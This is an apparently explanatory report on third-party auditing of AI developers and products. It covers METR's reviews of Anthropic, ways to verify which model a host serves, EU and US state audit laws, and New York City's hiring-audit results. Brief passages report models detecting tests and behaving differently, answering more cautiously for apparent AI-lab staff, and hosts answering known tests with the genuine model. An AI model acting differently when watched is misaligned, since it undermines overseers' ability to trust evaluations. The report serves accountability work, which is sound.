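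Withheld material does not always have this effect. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, and they judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Someone independent had to read both versions to tell the two cases apart.

The October review does not fit neatly into the assurance levels. Its reviewers had access to an unredacted safety argument, which belongs to AAL-2, but they had only that document, and even an AAL-1 auditor can test the model. They could find weak steps in Anthropic's reasoning but could not check whether Anthropic had described its evidence correctly.

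METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was already very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much".

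The terms had improved in one respect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with that report, explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on what was removed. Readers can now tell which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they cannot judge how good that evidence is. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

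Reviews like these can also change the document under review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published an updated review that anticipated them.

### Names, hashes and signed hardware

An auditor's findings can be correct for one model while customers use another. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions at once, including unfinished models, internal tools with wider permissions and models adapted for one customer. An accurate audit of the best-behaved version may still give a false picture of the company, a problem they call "portfolio blindness". They use "configuration drift" for changes to the system around a model whose parameters stay the same, such as a looser filter, a new tool or a rule that sends some users' requests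 to a different model.

The simplest protection is a version identifier, such as a name and a date. It prevents accidental mix-ups but, like the model's entry in the bill of materials, it can't prove which model the host is running.

A cryptographic hash, the "fingerprint" in the bill of materials, is much harder to fake. An auditor can publish the hash of the model they tested, and anyone with a copy of the file can check that it matches. This works well for an employer that runs an open model on its own machines. The check can fail for a model that gives nearly the same answers, because storing the same parameters in a more compact format changes the hash. A hash of the parameters also doesn't cover the scoring instructions or the filter, but the builder could include them by hashing a list of all the components and settings together.

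Hosted models pose a larger problem because the customer has no file to check, and a dishonest host could quote the correct hash while running a cheaper model. Hardware attestation addresses this. It is the chip-signed proof that secure enclaves use to show what software is running. If that software checks the model's hash and the customer's connection ends inside the protected part of the machine, the customer can link an answer to a particular file. Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only at AAL-4. For the screening product, an attestation from the host would cover the model but not the builder's server, where someone could still change the scoring instructions.

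A model's behavior can also change by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three faults in its infrastructure had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The model's name had not changed, and a hash of its parameters would probably not have changed either. Comparing the answers with earlier ones would have been more likely to reveal the faults.

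### Comparing the answers

An evaluator who has a trusted copy of a model can check a host by sending the same prompts to both. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies give different answers, and the evaluator has to compare how often each answer comes up. Suppose the trusted copy answers "interview" for a borderline CV 70% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. The evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The number of answers needed from each source is then about

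n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350.

Partial cheating is hard to catch because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the host sends only one request in ten to the substitute, "interview" comes back 69% of the time. The difference shrinks from ten percentage points to one, so the evaluator needs about 33,000 answers from each source.

Better tests use the full text of the answers and many different prompts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured how similar pairs of answers to the same prompt were. If the host is running the trusted model, its answers should on average be as similar to the trusted answers as they are to each other. The test statistic is the average similarity among the host's answers plus the average among the trusted answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups, and it should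 be close to zero for identical models. To decide whether a value is suspiciously large, the tester shuffles all the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups give a value at least as large.

With about ten answers per prompt, this test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced with the parameters Meta had released. This result applies only to services at that time, and a difference does not prove fraud. A host may have stored the parameters less precisely to save money (quantisation) or changed a setting. But the results of a safety test on Meta's original model would not automatically apply to those eleven services.

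Later work looked at hosts that try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined quantised models, random substitution, and hosts that recognise a known test and answer it with the genuine model. Methods that use only the text of the answers struggled to detect subtle or adaptive cheating. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many hosts don't provide them, so the paper also considers attested hardware. Brundage and colleagues (2026) included the statistical approach in AAL-2, where auditors would develop a "signature" of the audited model and compare it with that of the model customers reach.

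Some developers check the companies that host their models. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published a test that compares other firms' versions of its open model Kimi K2 with its own service, mainly on whether they call outside tools correctly. This is narrower than a comparison of all the text, but it can be more useful to someone building an application, who cares whether web search works and may not mind slightly different wording.

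For a closed model, only the developer, and perhaps its chosen hosts, can supply the trusted copy. The builder of the screening product can still check whether the model's behaviour has changed, by recording its answers to a fixed set of applications on the day of the red-team exercise and repeating the set every week. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the builder would get two or three a year, so it should repeat the test after a suspicious result before complaining to the host. It should also keep the applications secret and vary how it sends them, or a host could learn to recognise them. Even then, the builder would learn only that something had changed and would have to ask the host what it was.

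### The Llama 4 ranking

Developers sometimes have a version tested that the public can't use. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation and released a different version for download.

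Meta had disclosed that the ranked version was experimental, but in the small print of a chart, where few readers would notice it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference from the downloadable version clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. The ranked version tended to write long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

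A system builder who had chosen Maverick for its ranking would have received a different version from the one ranked. The difference was easy to demonstrate because one version was public and LMArena had kept the other's answers. If both versions had been closed, outsiders would have had to rely on Meta's small print.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many scores exaggerates quality, even unintentionally. If 27 equally good models each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. A version identifier doesn't show how many other versions the developer tried, which readers need to know to interpret the score.

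Even a test of the right model may not predict its behaviour in use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office can compel answers that METR had to negotiate for. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to provide the documentation the Act prescribes and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks the same fines as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. A request can therefore turn a vague public claim into a specific statement that the developer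 can be fined for getting wrong. For example, the Office might ask how many evaluations a developer ran before release and compare the answer with the results in its Model Report.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, the Commission can require corrections or restrict the model's availability in the EU. Unlike METR's reviewers, evaluators appointed in this way would have a right to access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

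These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office first used them on 29 August, when it sent two sets of requests. The first set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Since the Code of Practice exempts some models from outside testing, the Office could use these requests to check whether developers have used the exemptions properly.

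The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. It is discouraging that so many companies lacked a document that must be public, though the number may overstate the breaches, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Checking whether a published summary is accurate will be harder than finding a missing one, and the Office might need to sample the training data to do it.

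The AI Office also supervises a finished system if its maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model, or if the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. The Office's inspectors can then visit the maker's premises and interview people. They could do this if the developer sold its own screening product. The product in the running example comes from a separate builder, so a national authority supervises it, and the AI Office deals only with the model.

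### Complaints and whistleblowers

Article 89(2) gives system builders the right to complain to the AI Office that a model's developer has broken the Act. The builder must describe the facts, name the provisions it thinks were breached and explain why, and it can add evidence it has collected. The complaint does not decide anything by itself, but Mondaq notes that a well-supported one can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry and request information.

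Suppose the screening product's scores shift in March, the host confirms that the developer has released an update, and the developer's documentation still describes the old model. The builder could submit its weekly comparisons under Article 89(2) as evidence that the developer had failed to keep the documentation up to date. If the cloud host had instead substituted a cheaper model without telling the builder, Article 89(2) would not help, because the developer would have done nothing wrong. The builder would have to rely on its contract with the host.

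Independent evaluators do not have this right unless they also build systems. They can give their findings to a builder, or use Article 85, which lets anyone complain to the national authority about a breach of the Act. A rejected applicant can also complain, but few applicants will have the evidence to show that a model changed.

Employees may know things that no test would reveal, such as an instruction to leave a bad result out of a report. The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as staff, so it can protect an outside red-teamer who reports that a client hid a finding.

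California's SB 53 gives special protection only to employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer in another department who notices that the released model has a weaker filter than the tested one would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An outside contractor would not count as a covered employee under SB 53.

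## Who may evaluate, who pays, and when an audit is required

Most of the outside reviews described so far happened because a developer agreed to them, often on its own terms. Illinois will be the first American state to require a yearly audit of the largest developers. California has started by regulating auditors. It doesn't require developers to hire one, though the governor's advisers want to change that. Under both states' laws, the developer still chooses and pays its evaluator.

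### Illinois's annual audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the audit requirement as the significant step beyond the Californian and New York laws. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticizes New York's law for leaving the use of outside assessors almost entirely to the developer. In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party for an audit every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first counts as large, whichever is later.

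The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed Section 10 of the law, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons before staff use it widely, and the auditor finds that staff were already using two of six models before the developer tested them. Under the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly, the audit report must describe this deviation, explain the reason for it and recommend improvements, but it does not have to assess the quality of the tests.

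Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to determine whether the developer's published claims are true. For some claims, that would mean testing the model. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

Auditors can see all the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The bill doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to a model. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that auditors mainly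 need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. If he is right, the omission could be a serious gap.

The report must give findings on compliance, assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

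The developer makes the redactions, within the same limits that apply to its other documents, and even the state is entitled only to a redacted version. The bill doesn't require the auditor to state which conclusions depend on the removed passages. METR was able to do this in its later reviews of Anthropic.

The first fine for skipping the audit can't exceed $1 million, which may be less than a thorough audit would cost. Large developers probably care more about being seen to break the law than about either sum.

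### California's registered auditors

California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up two tiers of auditor. According to Mondaq, from January 2029 anyone who wants to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count. The red team that made 5,000 tries on the screening product would probably not have to register, because it was looking for faults in the product, not checking compliance. Outsiders who test a public model on their own initiative should also be unaffected.

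Registered auditors can't take a job if a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit. Their reports must give:

- the scope and objectives
- the results, with supporting documents
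- remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its own safety standards
- the audit's limitations
- a signed and dated statement on compliance.

The auditor must keep the report and its evidence for at least ten years. If an employer learns in 2031 that the screening product has marked down older applicants since 2029, investigators could still find out what the auditor looked at.

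The upper tier is voluntary. SB 813 lets the agency designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). The law's text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) allows an IVO to charge the tested firm reasonable market rates but not to accept a fee that depends on the result. An IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant change in its funding. The agency can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons that include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and weak cybersecurity.

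SB 813 states that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. The incentive to get an audit is its possible use in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. If a rejected applicant sues the builder of the screening product, the builder could show the court its audit. But the applicant could use it too, for example if the audit found lower scores for women and the builder ignored the finding. A builder worried about this may ask its auditor to examine only areas where it expects good results, so the audit's weight in court should depend on its scope.

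### How independent is independent?

The laws' definitions of independence overlap but differ. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has any operational or management dependence on the tested firm, and whether it can reach conclusions free of the firm's control. The EU's Code of Practice uses almost the same test for an "independent external" evaluator, but also rules out financial dependence.

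An evaluator might earn 80% of its income from one developer but own no shares in it and manage its own staff. Illinois would probably accept this evaluator, because the law expressly allows the developer to pay its auditor. The European definition would probably exclude it, since losing that client would ruin it. In California, the agency would have to decide whether the relationship affects the evaluator's judgement. The European definition can't sensibly exclude every evaluator that takes fees from a developer, because developers are expected under the Code to appoint their own evaluators. Someone still has to decide how large a share of income amounts to dependence.

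### What the states may require next

Governor Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026, nine days after the two laws. It brings the criteria for IVOs forward to May 2027 and the registry to December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether frontier developers should have to keep an IVO on site, and whether an IVO should have to verify the documents developers publish under SB 53.

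The group's recommendations, released on 18 November, would replace much of the voluntary scheme. Random Lengths News reports that they would require independent testing against minimum state standards throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or skill. The state would also consider assigning evaluators to developers, so that developers no longer hire their own. The recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would cover outside red-teamers, whom SB 53 does not protect.

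None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts, and legislators can't introduce new bills before 7 December. The recommendations are also limited to catastrophic risk. The group argues that a system of credentialed auditors will make it easier to assess other harms later. The licensing rules may help with that, but an expert on pathogens can't simply switch to checking whether a hiring product treats older applicants fairly.

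Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend legislation. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The federal proposals

No federal law requires an audit. In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes the use of internal and external auditors, but the accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

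One of three bills that would go further is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create duties that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits. As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on subjects including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In November, Trahan outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. This version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

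The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released it as an outline on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act would introduce outside checks on developers' work, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger rules. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the newsletter Transformer. Transformer also covers Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

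As of early December, none of the three bills had become law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its new members take office in January will have to be reintroduced, when Democrats will have majorities in both chambers.

Illinois will also let developers comply with parts of its law by following a federal law that the state has designated, but the federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

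### When the tested firm chooses its evaluator

Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the result, which removes the most obvious pressure on evaluators, but the hope of being invited back creates a subtler one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her asking what they leave unsaid as a result. At a state senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR described a similar "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Evaluators that charge nothing can feel this pressure too, because they still depend on the laboratories for access.

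Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

Shopping around for an evaluator causes harm even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the screening product has a serious fault, and four honest evaluators who own no shares in the builder would find it with chances of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A builder that wants a clean report hires the weakest evaluator, so the fault has a 30% chance of being found. If an official picked one of the four at random, the chance would be 60%. If the official picked two at random and they worked independently, it would be about 86%.

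The last figure is optimistic, because evaluators who use the same standard tests will tend to miss the same faults. But the example shows that rules about shareholdings and fees can't solve the whole problem, since they make the evaluator honest without affecting which honest evaluator gets the job.

### Remedies and their costs

Nobody seems to have published cost estimates for the main remedies. The rough costs below assume five frontier laboratories and $1 million for a moderately deep audit, the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate.

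| Remedy | Who backs it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund | Siegel-Singh; Anthropic | About $5 million a year, plus administration |
| The state assigns evaluators | California's expert group, as an option to consider | The same fees, plus an office to make the assignments |
| Several evaluators get equal access | More than 200 researchers and evaluators, in an open letter | About $5 million a year more for a second audit of each laboratory |
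| Evaluators control what they publish | The same letter | Little money, but more risk to developers' secrets |
| A cooling-off period for former staff | California, in AB 1405 | Little money, but fewer experts to choose from |
| A public body licenses auditors | California's expert group; Virginia is studying it | Staff able to judge auditors' technical work |

These sums are small for companies of this size. Writing about Europe, interface likewise argues that outside assessments would cost the big developers almost nothing compared with training. It adds that small firms building on their models can't demand assessments because developers offer "take it or leave it" terms. Compulsory assessment of the model would give those firms evidence they lack the power to negotiate for. The builder of the screening product would still have to pay to test its own fine-tuned version, and a small company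 may not be able to afford even the lightest audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

Commenters to NTIA suggested ways to limit costs, including having a shared board write one set of audit standards for everyone and letting auditors ask specific questions about data without receiving all of it. The second approach would also protect secrets, but it suits auditors who already know what to ask.

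A shared fund would help less than it appears to if developers still chose who received the money. In the example of the four evaluators, the builder would pick the weakest one no matter who paid. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluator, as the Californian group suggests. The group also proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. While audits remain voluntary, the surcharge would discourage developers from commissioning them.

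The open letter asks for multiple evaluators with the same access as a company's own safety staff, and for full editorial control. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this, with outside evaluators placed inside frontier companies and given access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks keeping any such right defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects decisions about what to redact to be political and commercial. Some redaction seems unavoidable for security, but a second evaluator, or an official with the full text, could check whether each removal was justified.

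Working inside the company also creates a conflict of interest. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and end up criticising their friends. Edwards calls this a recipe for "cultural capture". Rotating auditors regularly would help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

An evaluator's identity may affect the results. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be working for. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be working for employees of AI laboratories. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

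AB 1405's cooling-off period, as Mondaq describes it, covers only people who move from developing AI to auditing it. It stops an engineer from leaving a developer in March and auditing their old project in June, but it wouldn't stop an auditor from being lenient with a company where they hope to work next year.

People who want a public body to oversee auditors disagree about how much of the auditing it should do itself. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act, favours a competitive market of independent verifiers accountable for real-world results, because he thinks fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a new market may be unnecessary for about five laboratories, and that government assessments could be faster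 and more independent. It also warns that a federal check before release would be only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency running it.

Competition improves a service when the buyer wants quality. An employer choosing a screening product wants an accurate audit, but the builder who pays for the audit may want a lenient one. Freedman's verifiers would therefore need a strong penalty for missing faults, such as losing their licence. Even that penalty would work slowly for catastrophic risks, because a verifier's mistake might be discovered only after the harm. The case for public evaluators looks stronger for five laboratories, but a government would probably need private ones to cover thousands of downstream products.

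### Compulsory checks and minimal compliance

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports outside assessment but worries about poorly designed laws requiring it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT thinks New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools was too narrow to change much.

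Jefferson Public Radio reports that the guidance calls for a wide range of skills, from cybersecurity and physical safety to privacy, bias and mental health. It also calls for auditors to examine incentives inside the company. An auditor of the screening product might find that the builder pays its engineers bonuses for releasing updates on time but not for finding bias. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this incentive, which would help explain why the engineers skipped four of the 40 checks.

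Assessments also need to lead companies to change their behaviour. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the guidance and once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers can't achieve this without other tools to support them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports CDT's concerns that rules may become "regulatory moats" that established companies can afford and newcomers can't, and that industry proposals may miss harms to civil rights because they mostly target catastrophic risk.

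Illinois only partly meets these conditions. Its auditors must assess internal controls and recommend improvements, but developers don't have to accept the recommendations. The state can punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, so an audit that finds such a breach has more force than one that finds a framework too weak.

CDT's Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to get the cooperation they need to bring about deeper changes. A developer under the Illinois law might hand over the required documents but refuse any further requests. It might also weaken its framework so that next year's audit goes smoothly.

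A company can decline a voluntary assessment. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, mentioned no outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. Brundage's institute, AVERI, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Bauer-Kahan also argues that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing for show.

Both sides may be right about different companies. A developer that already gives evaluators generous access could cut back to the legal minimum, while one that gives none would have to start. The benefit of opening up closed companies probably matters more, because outsiders know least about the companies that refuse voluntary checks. Lawmakers can limit the cutbacks by making good work visible. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality, and the published reports in Illinois will make some of this possible.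 Readers should be able to tell from the description of methods whether an auditor spent three days reading policies or two months repeating tests.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for rigorously auditing a frontier model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the case for making it a profession. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start date left roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

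Auditing the frontier laboratories would not take many people. METR's review of automated research at Anthropic took 44 person-weeks. One such review a year at each of five laboratories would take 220 person-weeks, or about five people working full time. Covering the Code of Practice's four systemic risks in the same depth would take about 20 people. Chiodo would want more, because he thinks any role on the development team that is missing from the audit team goes unaudited. But the auditors would have to be people the laboratories also want to hire, and a cooling-off period temporarily rules out some of those with the most relevant experience.

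Products such as the screening tool need far more evaluators, with less specialised knowledge. For hiring products alone, if 500 builders each needed a yearly audit by four people lasting four weeks, the work would occupy about 180 people full time. Accountants could do some of it, since AB 1405 treats licensed accountants in good standing as meeting some of its independence and reporting rules. An accountant can check whether the builder kept its bias records for all 40 updates, but testing whether white text in a CV raises an applicant's score takes someone who knows how to attack a model.

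## What older disclosure and audit rules have achieved

Illinois's first audits of AI developers are more than a year away, but some older disclosure and audit rules have been in force long enough to judge. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring tools, the EU requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and the United States requires nutrition labels on packaged food.

### Three gaps

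*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes three ways a disclosure rule can fail. A "specification gap" means the required information doesn't serve the rule's aim. An "enforcement gap" means nobody makes firms comply or checks that their disclosures are true. An "impact gap" means even useful, accurate information changes nothing. The paper applies these tests to disclosures about training data.

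It finds specification gaps by working out the least information that would serve each aim. A buyer can learn from a general description of the data whether it includes personal information. But someone who wants to know whether their own CV is in the data needs an answer about that document, which no current law requires developers to give. An auditor checking whether past hiring records resemble today's applicants needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that would not settle whether the screening product is fair, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training. Someone worried about biased scores will usually learn more by testing the scores than by reading about the data.

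After industry groups objected to a draft of AB 2013, California's law on training data, legislators weakened the disclosure requirement from "a description" of the datasets to "a high-level summary".

AB 2013 also assigns no agency to enforce it, so the Attorney General would probably have to use a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A copyright lawsuit could cost a developer far more than those penalties, so developers have good reason to disclose as little as possible.

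The impact gap closes only if readers understand the information, have alternatives to switch to, and put enough pressure on firms through their choices to make them improve. If every model that writes news well was trained on copyrighted articles, a buyer who objects has no alternative. The paper therefore recommends designing disclosures for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and non-profits, who can study the details and explain them to everyone else. Independent evaluators could fill the same role.

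### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An independent auditor must examine each covered tool an employer uses every year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main result is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Employers in New York must publish the ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum.

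For tools that give scores, like the screening product, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) argue in *Auditing the Audits* that the published measures don't reflect how employers use the tools. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which suggests little disparity. But if recruiters read only the top tenth of applications, which includes 14% of the men and 6% of the women, the ratio for applications that get read is 0.43.

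Auditors can also pool data from several employers and kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing a tool's overall ratio from its ratio for each position. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If half the men and half the women apply for each kind of job, the pooled ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity, although the ratio for each kind of job is 0.6.

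According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules leave other important choices to the auditor, including how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can therefore consist of arithmetic on an employer's records, without anyone submitting test applications.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Through these searches and a follow-up survey, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report.

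The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. Two employers can therefore use the same software with only one of them covered, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

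Only nine of the 386 ratios that employers published were below 0.8, which seems suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense because the law's fines of up to $1,500 a day come to at most $547,500 a year for one violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much costlier discrimination case.

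Later reports were less favorable. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. Evidently, some employers will publish bad results when the law requires it.

But 83% of these audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and the group of x other applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. In this worst case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and the figure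 fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants were distributed like the known ones.

Some audits used invented data, which the law allows when real data is too scarce. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the tool. Many reports also lacked a version number, and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. If a ratio improved, readers couldn't tell whether the vendor had fixed the tool or the auditor had used different data.

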